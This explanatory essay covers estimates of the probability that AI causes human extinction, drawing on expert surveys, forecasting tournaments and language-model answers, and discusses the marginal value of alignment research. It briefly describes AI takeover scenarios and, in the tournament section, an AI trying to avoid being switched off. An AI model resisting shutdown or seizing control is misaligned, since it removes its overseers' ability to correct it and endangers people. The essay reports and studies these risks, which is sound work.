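# Estimating the probability that AI causes human extinction, and the marginal value of alignment research

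## What is being estimated, and in what units

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn most of their behaviour from training data rather than from rules written by developers. Some researchers think this process could produce a system much more capable than people that pursues aims nobody intended, at the cost of human control or human life. Others consider this very unlikely. Estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction range from almost zero to almost one, and donors, research managers and people choosing a career rely on them.

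Their decisions also depend on how far more research would reduce the risk. Alignment research is technical work to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Safety research is the wider category, which also includes other technical work that lowers the risk from AI. A donor who might pay for more of this work needs to know how large the risk is and how far one more researcher would reduce it. Rose Hadshar notes, in an analysis written with the Forecasting Research Institute, that if nothing can reduce the risk, its size makes no difference to what anyone should do.

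### The outcomes

Extinction means the death of every human being. It is the narrowest of the events people mean when they give a "p(doom)", an informal term for their probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. The term has no fixed definition, so two people who both answer 20% may be referring to different events.

An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center, described it in a November 2026 lecture. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that anyone who tried to stop the systems would be as powerless as a private citizen facing the US military.

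Disempowerment is humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, whether or not people survive. A lasting takeover would cause it, but so could a slow process without a takeover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes people handing decisions to AI systems one at a time, each time for a sensible reason, until they can no longer manage without them.

Existential catastrophe is a wider category still, covering extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives two examples of such a loss: a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to hold power for ever, and a war after which a much smaller humanity never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. The threshold is loose, and Greaves would accept a cut-off of either 50% or 90% of the future's expected value lost. Permanence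 is also hard to observe, since people living under a new regime could not be certain that it would last. A takeover is not automatically an existential catastrophe, since Greaves allows that successors with the intelligence and sentience that make human lives matter might have a future worth as much as humanity's.

The forecasting studies define a global catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of people alive die within five years. The review *Extinction of the human species* notes that the related term "global catastrophic risk" has no single crisp definition. Grey and Segerie also use a threshold of about 10% of the world's population, but they count everyone affected, not only those who die, and they reserve the label for events from which humanity can recover. The forecasters' definition has no such limit, so it also covers sudden extinction.

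Christiano's estimates show how much the choice of outcome matters. He published a set of them in 2023 because people kept misreading single figures he had given in interviews. In that set, "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's 2023 estimate | Components |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI systems that humans build; 7% by systems that those AI systems build later |
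| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% mass death without a takeover; 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

A journalist could fairly report Christiano's p(doom) as 22% or 46%, or as 11% if counting only deaths from a takeover. None of these is a probability of human extinction. By "most humans" he meant more than half, so his probability that everyone dies within those ten years could be anything up to 20%. The 9% is also not clearly a risk "from AI", because it includes wars that break out while AI is speeding up change of every kind.

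He also asked readers to treat his estimates as having "0.5 significant figures", and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his daily work, and he advised against deferring even to that.

### What the probability of a single event means

For a coin or a common disease, a probability can stand for a frequency, the share of cases in a long series that turn out a certain way. Humanity will build its first superhuman AI only once, so there is no such series to count. Arbital's *Probability interpretations* illustrates this problem with the 2016 US presidential election. In June of that year, a strict frequentist could say nothing rigorous about whether Hillary Clinton would win in November.

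People who estimate the probability that AI causes human extinction are reporting a credence, a probability that expresses one person's degree of belief. This is a standard use of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes how philosophers represent a person's opinions as a probability function, and learning as a change in that function.

Betting gives a credence its practical meaning. Someone with a credence of 10% in an event regards 10 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Betting also shows why credences should be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. Suppose a person believes that every AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe, but gives takeover a probability of 22% and existential catastrophe 15%. A bookmaker can sell this person a takeover ticket for 22 cents and buy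 a catastrophe ticket from them for 15 cents, which leaves the person 7 cents down. The person then loses money in every outcome they consider possible. If a takeover happens, it is also a catastrophe, so the two payouts cancel and the person is still 7 cents down. If neither happens, there are no payouts and the loss is the same. If a catastrophe happens without a takeover, the person owes the bookmaker $1 and loses $1.07 in total.

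The betting test is hard to apply to extinction, because no one who bet on it would be alive to collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* makes the similar point that a bet on an event nobody can verify cannot reveal what the bettor believes. Coherence is still required, but it rules out little, since a person who says 0.1% and a person who says 90% can both be coherent.

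The argument between them is therefore about evidence. Greaves distinguishes a person's credence from the evidential probability, which is how likely the outcome is given the person's evidence, whatever they believe. Both differ from objective chance, which is presumably what President Kennedy meant when he put the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". An estimate of extinction risk is an attempt to work out the evidential probability, not a measurement, even when it is given to a decimal place.

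### Conditional and unconditional estimates

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the supposition that another has happened. An unconditional estimate averages over the suppositions. If E is extinction and A is the arrival of powerful AI by some date, then

P(E) = P(A) × P(E given A) + P(not A) × P(E given not A).

Two people can agree on how dangerous powerful AI would be and still give very different unconditional probabilities of extinction, because one of them doubts that it will arrive within the period the estimate covers.

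Hadshar's analysis includes both unconditional and conditional estimates from the same people, who had taken part in a 2022 forecasting tournament. They included AI experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions). Among the 78 superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey, the median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.225%. The median rose to 1% if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The AI experts' medians were 2% and 6%, respectively.

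Under the formula, a forecaster who gave an unconditional probability of 0.225% and a probability of 1% conditional on AGI by 2070, both for the same event, could consistently give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance. For the experts' pair, the ceiling is about 33%. These inferences are rough because the two medians may come from different people and the follow-up question did not specify AI as the cause. Still, much of the apparent lack of concern about AI in the unconditional figures may be doubt that AGI will arrive by 2070.

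Estimates also depend on the assumed human response. Christiano's 2023 figures were all-things-considered estimates, so they allowed for the efforts he expected people to make. He put the chance that human-built AI systems take over at 15% in his main list, but at about 50% if people made no effort to avoid a takeover. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes by 2100 at one in six (quoted in Thorstad 2022, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*). That estimate also assumes that humanity will take the danger seriously, and Ord thought the risk would be about twice as high under business as usual.

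Christiano's gap of 35 percentage points is the estimated effect of removing every precaution by every company and government at once, so it does not measure the value of safety research alone. Christiano also doubted that "no effort" described a coherent possibility. The gap does show that a forecast which already counts on future safety work is a poor guide to what would happen if people, reassured by the forecast, stopped doing that work.

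People tend to drop the conditions on an estimate when they repeat it. Wells reports that Christiano, in a 2026 lecture, called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible. Christiano hoped the real figure was lower, because governments might slow things down. A few days later he told Patel, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. Constantin (2026) reported the remark under the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, which gives a point estimate where Christiano had chosen between two orders of magnitude. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

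### Risk over time

Christiano's one-year and three-year figures need a common scale before anyone can compare them. The hazard rate supplies it. This is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Write h(t) for the hazard at time t and S(t) for the probability that humanity has come through safely up to then. In a short interval dt, S falls by S(t) × h(t) × dt. Adding up these falls from now until time T gives S(T) = exp(−H), where H is the sum of the hazard over the whole period (for a hazard that changes continuously, its integral). The total risk is therefore

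P = 1 − exp(−H).

P is almost equal to H when H is small, so adding up yearly risks gives nearly the right total. The sum overstates the total risk as H grows. For example, a hazard of 0.1 a year for ten years gives H = 1, but the total risk is 63%.

A 10% risk over one year corresponds to a hazard of about 0.105 per year. If that rate held for three years, the cumulative hazard H would be 0.316 and the total risk 27%. A 50% risk over three years requires H = 0.693, an average of 0.231 a year, which is more than twice the one-year rate. The two estimates are compatible because the 50% figure assumes the fastest possible development, and Christiano also said that much of the risk lies beyond the first year.

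Risks over long periods can also be converted into risks over short ones. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, turns forecasts for 2023 to 2100 into annual risks by finding the constant yearly rate that would produce the same total. A 3% risk by 2100 comes to about 0.04% a year. The arithmetic is fine, but few people think the risk from AI is the same every year. Christiano expected almost all of the takeover risk to fall within ten years of powerful AI.

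### What one more unit of research changes

Let P(R) be the total risk when the world does R units of research, where a unit might be a researcher's career or a million dollars. The marginal effect of research is the fall in risk from one more unit:

P(R) − P(R + 1).

The research has to cause the fall in risk. Ord distinguishes reducing a risk from learning that it was lower all along, using climate change as an example. The outlook there improved partly because action lowered emissions and partly because of evidence that the climate is less sensitive to emissions than people had feared. Similarly, an experiment that finds AI systems better behaved than expected may lower everyone's estimate of the risk without making anyone safer, unless somebody acts on the result.

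The value of a discovery also depends on when it is made. Suppose the hazard is 0.02 a year for five years and 0.002 a year for the twenty years after that. Then H is 0.14 and the total risk is 13.1%. A discovery that halves the hazard from today lowers the total to 6.8%. The same discovery five years later lowers it only to 11.3%, because most of the hazard falls in the first five years.

The value of a unit of research is its marginal effect times what is at stake, which depends partly on the risk that remains afterwards. Thorstad uses a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 2%, cutting it by one percentage point in this century alone is worth half a century of human existence. If it is 20%, the same cut is worth a twentieth of a century, because humanity would still face a 20% risk in every later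 century. The result changes if the danger is temporary, so the value of safety research done now can depend on the level of risk in later centuries.

The average effect is the total reduction in risk that a field has achieved, divided by all the units of effort that went into it. It equals the marginal effect only if every unit achieves the same amount, which is seldom true of research. The first people in a field can take the easiest problems, and later arrivals may duplicate work that would have happened anyway. In many models, each doubling of effort produces the same further reduction. The marginal effect can also rise with effort, if early work achieves little until a field has enough people to finish something.

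The average value of alignment research is easily mistaken for its marginal value. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, an online estimate, includes a correction made after a reader's comment. The correction assumes that each additional researcher contributes less than the one before, and counts only the effect of adding one researcher to the present number. The tournament forecasters also distinguished the size of a risk from the value of spending more on it. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons about twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2100, at 4% against 2.13%. Yet when Hadshar's colleagues asked how to divide an additional $10,000, AI received the largest share. When asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world that was not yet spending anything on such risks, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first. Hadshar suggests that they saw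 AI as underfunded at the margin.

Effects this small are easier to express in microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe, so one percentage point is 10,000 microdooms. The unit measures absolute change, so going from 20% to 19% averts as many microdooms as going from 2% to 1%. With about eight billion people alive, averting one microdoom saves about 8,000 present lives in expectation if the catastrophe would kill everyone. It saves fewer if some of the catastrophes would leave people alive but ruled by a dictatorship or by machines.

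Suppose a field of 1,000 researchers has lowered the risk from 12% to 10%. It has averted 20,000 microdooms, an average of 20 per researcher. The same fall in risk is consistent with very different contributions from the next recruit. If everyone contributed equally and the next recruit does the same, that person adds another 20. If the first 200 researchers averted 19,000 of the total, the other 800 averaged 1.25 each, and the next recruit may add about one. If the field is a few people short of completing a method that works, the next recruit could add far more than 20.

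## Surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists

News reports often give 5% as AI researchers' estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. The figure comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest published results are from the 2023 survey. In July 2025, Grace promised the 2024 results "soon" in reply to a question from AlexChalk in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). She later repeated the promise in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey.

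For the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published the year before at six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work. To avoid attracting people with strong views on risk, they described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a rate of 15%, which is about normal for a survey of this size. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it.

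Nearly every respondent answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. In one, they assumed that someone will eventually build high-level machine intelligence (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) and divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. For the other, each respondent received one of three wordings at random.

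| What respondents gave a probability for | Horizon | Answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence has "extremely bad" effects, "e.g. human extinction" | Long run | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment (the general question) | None | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 661 | 10% | 51% |
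| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

None of the four rows gives the probability of human extinction alone, because each also covers outcomes in which people survive. AI Impacts acknowledges that extinction may be only a small part of what respondents had in mind, since some described other outcomes in their comments.

### Reading the 5%

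Researchers' estimates vary widely. Using the survey's public data, Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 70%. The mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median.

Suppose five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 70%. The median is 5% and the mean is 17.2%. If the most worried person says 20% instead, the mean drops to 7.2% and the median stays at 5%. The median describes the researcher in the middle. A reader who gives each respondent the same chance of being right should use the mean, because the reader's own probability is then the average of all the answers. But a minority of very high answers largely determines the mean, and some of those people may have answered carelessly.

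The median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 10% when the question specified losing control of AI, but 5% when it asked about AI advances in general. These medians appear to contradict each other, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause that outcome and so cannot be more probable than the outcome itself. Most of the gap comes from respondents' preference for round numbers. On the general question, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more, so at most about 3% gave an answer between 5% and 10%. With so few answers in between, the median would have doubled if four more respondents in every hundred had answered 10% or more. Two random groups of this size could differ by that much by chance.

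Another inconsistency is harder to explain. "Extremely bad" effects should be at least as likely as extinction or severe disempowerment, and respondents asked about them were also told to assume high-level machine intelligence. Both differences should raise the estimates. Yet within a few minutes, the same population gave a mean of 9% for extremely bad effects and 16% for the general question about extinction or severe disempowerment. Perhaps people who have to divide 100% among five outcomes assign more to the good and middling ones.

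The median for extremely bad effects was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, even though respondents collectively forecast a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 in the later survey, compared with 2060 in the earlier one. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey by another team, in which 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave a median probability of 2% for extremely bad effects.

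### The people who did not answer

Of the people with working addresses, 85% never responded, and their opinions could change the result. On the question about long-run effects, 58% of respondents put the probability of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more, and 42% put it lower. The median for everyone contacted would fall below 5% if about 51% of non-respondents put it lower, only nine percentage points more than among respondents. The median might fall only to 3% or 2%, which would not show that the field thinks AI is safe. But with a response rate of 15%, the survey cannot establish that the typical researcher's figure is 5% rather than somewhat less.

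Grace's team looked for such a difference by comparing 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents, using public information. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Seniority mattered little to opinion, since 59% of the highly cited group put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more, almost the same share as everyone else. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, against 5% for those from North America and Europe. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond, which may have lowered the results.

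Critics more often suspect that people already worried about AI were more likely to take the survey. AI Impacts has a good answer to this. The median on the extinction questions was still 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so the 5% figure was not produced by people with a strong interest in the subject. The median was 9% among those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal. An appendix table in the paper shows a far larger gap between the groups on the long-run question, with 71% of the second group putting the probability of extremely bad outcomes above 10%, but that cannot be right if the group's median was 5%, as another table in the same appendix lists it.

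Sceptics may still have stayed away. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to assuming that high-level machine intelligence will exist. His objection to that assumption does not apply to the general question, which did not include it and drew higher answers on average. Still, 492 people opened the survey in 2023 and left without answering anything, and nobody knows how many of them shared his objections. In 2024 Grace invited non-respondents to give their reasons. Only twelve did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

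### What researchers worry about, and how well they forecast

A larger survey seems to point the other way. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and concluded that existential risk is not the main worry for most of the field. AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4%, so non-response is an even bigger problem there. The two results are compatible in any case, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about something nearly certain to happen. In Grace's 2023 survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals was not among the top five concerns.

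Respondents also gave opinions on the value of research, the second quantity a donor needs. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research, defined broadly enough to include policy work, more priority than it had. The survey also described one technical problem, that an advanced system may do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. A majority, 54%, called this problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. That last answer is an opinion about the marginal value of alignment research, though a vague one, and most of the respondents do not do such research.

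None of these answers shows that researchers can forecast well. In the same survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the equivalent date for every *occupation* at 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so a 69-year gap is hard to defend. Their forecast for when high-level machine intelligence would reach a 50% chance was 17 years from 2023 when they were asked for a year, but 34 years when they were asked for probabilities by fixed dates. If the form of a question can double a forecast about the respondents' own technology, their answers about extinction deserve even less trust. Experiments with the public have found that answer format affects extinction estimates even more.

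Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. The survey does show that in 2023 concern about extreme outcomes extended well beyond a few campaigners and included serious AI researchers. Determining whether the risk is 0.5% or 15% requires other evidence.

### Safety specialists at the 2026 Summit

People who work on existential risk give much higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people gave 70% or more.

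The question did not name AI as the cause, and at least one respondent counted nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also disagreed about disempowerment. One did not count a future in which human preferences still have a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer exist. Another put the probability of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was quite likely, and not necessarily bad. Some of the gap between 25% and the researchers' 5% may therefore come from differences in what people thought they were estimating.

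Selection probably accounts for more of it. People who think the risk is negligible seldom make a career of reducing it, so a survey of this profession would produce high estimates whether or not the risk is high. The specialists also know the arguments better than most AI researchers do, which is a reason to listen to them. Both effects raise the average, and the survey can't separate them. Selection also favours people who expect powerful AI soon, since those who don't expect it until the next century have less reason to work on it now. The attendees' median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

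Critics raised a narrower objection when the organisers published the results online. One argued that the Summit had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, polled them, and then presented the result as the views of the field's leaders. They guessed that this circle represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another commenter listed groups with different outlooks, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee replied that roughly half of these groups had decent representation.

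The organisers accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people who believe in it. They thought the memos had less influence than the critic claimed, because attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent and many people had probably completed the survey before reading them. They also pointed to the wide range of answers, which is a fair reply to the charge of an echo chamber but doesn't make 25% a neutral estimate.

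Specialists in the same survey could each choose up to three of fourteen areas that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth. If everyone had picked three areas at random, about 21% would have chosen each one. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States all came higher. When asked about types of risk, 43 of the 59 wanted more effort on the risk of people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Opinion leaned slightly towards less effort on takeover by misaligned AI, mainly because of attendees who expected AGI after 2032.

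The organisers asked about the current margin, so these answers do not mean that technical research is useless. Some attendees may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one cause means less for another, while others may have assumed a growing one. In their memos for the event, attendees broadly agreed that the field lacks talented people, not money. If so, a donor might find few good ways to spend another million dollars on technical research, even though one more excellent researcher would be very valuable.

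### Public statements in autumn 2026

By late 2026, more than half of the respondents to a new survey of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In Grace's 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while 39% preferred faster progress. This suggests that opinion has shifted towards a slowdown, but the questions differed and the two surveys may have reached different kinds of researcher. Nor can the risk respondents perceive be inferred from their support for a slowdown, since someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% may favour one, while someone who puts it at 20% may oppose it as unworkable.

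Several well-known people gave figures of their own in 2026, for different events:

- Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.
- Paul Christiano's figure of about 10% was for an AI takeover within one year.
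- Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in a comment on the Summit results that a takeover within ten years was about 35% likely.

Nanda's and Christiano's similar figures are hardly comparable, because a takeover might leave most people alive. Christiano's figure can be compared with Shlegeris's 35% risk over ten years, which corresponds to about 4% a year if the hazard is constant. Christiano saw more than twice that danger in the first year alone. Journalists or other specialists sought these people out because they have something to say about the risk, so they are a poor sample of opinion even within the field.

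### Language models' answers

In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the survey's general question, word for word. Each model gave a probability, a 90% interval, a likely cause and a short explanation. Kauk ran every query five times at every level of reasoning the model offered. At default settings, the models' median was 10.0% and their mean was 10.2%. The middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. In 88% of answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

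This close agreement is less impressive because the models did not reach it separately. Developers train them on much of the same text, which probably includes the published survey results, and then adjust how they answer sensitive questions. References to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities appeared in 18% of the models' explanations. Kauk concludes that the models plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by that later training. Treating them as 241 independent experts would give the mean a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, but that precision would apply to what language models tend to answer and have almost no bearing on the size of the risk.

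Two of the patterns are harder to explain as copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates: a typical model's figure rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates but raised the upper end of the models' intervals. Kauk allows that capable models might have information about their own abilities that the surveys do not capture, but the results do not show this. More capable models may instead have absorbed more of the writing by people who worry about AI. Training a model without any published estimates would test whether it still gives an estimate of 10%. Until someone does that, anyone who treats a chatbot's estimate as independent of the researchers' survey may be counting the same evidence twice.

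## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

The researchers who answered Grace's survey spent about 16 minutes on it. Participants in a forecasting tournament spend weeks or months on similar questions, argue with people who disagree, and can win money for good work. The largest tournament on human extinction, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited 169 people for it, about half of them superforecasters and half experts in fields including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

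### The tournament of 2022

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts along the way. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* lists prizes for persuading other participants, for correctly forecasting intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and for correctly guessing other people's forecasts. Most of the prize money rewarded these rather than predictions of extinction.

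| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a global catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

Both groups thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe, largely because killing everyone would be hard. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara. Another argued that an AI trying to avoid being switched off would have no reason to hunt down people on every small island.

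Participants disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Seven put the risk of AI-caused extinction at exactly zero. Among the rest, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after months of argument neither side had materially moved the other, despite incentives to share their best arguments. People who weigh the same evidence rationally should move closer together. The paper suggests that participants instead looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when the outcome was too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. The strongest believers in AI risk fit this account, since their forecasts were extreme on long-range questions but not on short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

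There are also more mundane explanations. One superforecaster complained afterwards that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions when a few central ones needed all the attention. Another participant said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. The background reading may also have kept the experts from changing their estimates. It listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%.

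### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasters usually learn how accurate they are from a scoring rule such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). This cannot work for extinction, because nobody would be left to calculate the score if humanity died out, and if humanity survives, forecasts of 0.38% and 3% both score well.

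Human survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters' figure over the experts' by a factor of only 0.9962 / 0.97, or 1.027. Someone who had considered the two figures equally likely to be right would then give the superforecasters' figure a 50.7% chance. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in its favour would require about 112 independent worlds like this one to all survive the century.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose a substitute called reciprocal scoring. The organisers put skilled forecasters into teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. Teams get their scores within days, even for questions about 2100. If a team cannot communicate with its counterpart and expects it to work honestly, its best guess about the other team's answer is its own best estimate of the truth. The method fails if the teams collude or settle on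 an obvious round number, so the organisers need rules that discourage both. Even with good rules, the method rewards forecasters for repeating a mistake they all share.

For questions beyond 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which measures how well participants predict other people's views. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who scored better gave lower estimates of risk. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for AI-caused extinction, less than a quarter of the figure for superforecasters as a whole. People with good reciprocal scores tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, so this is some evidence for the lower figures. But superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups predicted experts about equally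 well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may simply have known one another's views.

The other substitute for scoring forecasters on extinction is to score them on short-term indicators, which are events that should come before it. Karger and colleagues recommend clusters of early warning signs, each closely related to the long-run danger but only loosely related to the others, so that they do not all measure the same thing. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find such signs for AI risk by asking experts to build simplified networks of questions whose answers would be most informative about the final outcome.

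### Percentages or odds

FRI also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI by then. In a follow-up, people from the same sample answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, the latter 600,000 times lower than the earlier 2%.

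The experiment changed two things at once, so it cannot show whether the odds format or the list of rare events had the larger effect. Either way, most of these people had no settled probability to report. They seem to have thought that extinction was possible but unlikely, and to have picked a number that looked low on whichever scale they were given. 1% looks low as a percentage, but 1 in 100 looks alarmingly high next to a list of rare events.

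Nobody ran the same comparison with the tournament's participants. An FRI employee expected a smaller effect among them, because the experts already had opinions about the risks and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect much smaller than a factor of 600,000 could still be large. If the format changed the experts' answers by even a factor of ten, the change would be larger than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

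### How the near-term forecasts turned out

Three years after the tournament, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

| Result | Probability superforecasters gave it | Probability experts gave it |
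|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But a single mistake about how fast language models would improve could account for all four, so they are not independent. Counted as one surprise, they favour the experts by a factor of about three, which is a good reason to prefer the experts on the speed of AI progress.

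Experts overestimated progress in green technology by more than superforecasters did. They expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, but it removed 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were much more accurate than the educated public, but no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

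Accuracy on these questions did not predict views on extinction. Its correlations with forecasts of every long-run risk were close to zero, and the most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate. But the test was weak, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that did not happen, and such questions do little to distinguish good forecasters from lazy ones. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

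We therefore still don't know how well skill at forecasting months ahead carries over to forecasting decades ahead. Karger and colleagues take seriously the objection that accuracy quickly falls to chance as the forecasting horizon lengthens. They reply that forecasters who can see only a few years ahead can still be useful if they revise their views quickly enough for governments to act. This supports using the tournaments as a warning system, but does little to support any estimate for 2100.

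The same gap in the evidence affects machine forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026, AI systems probably matched superforecasters on short-term questions. In September, FRI began publishing weekly forecasts of catastrophes by a group of leading models, described in *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). These models' track record also comes from questions that were resolved soon after the forecasts.

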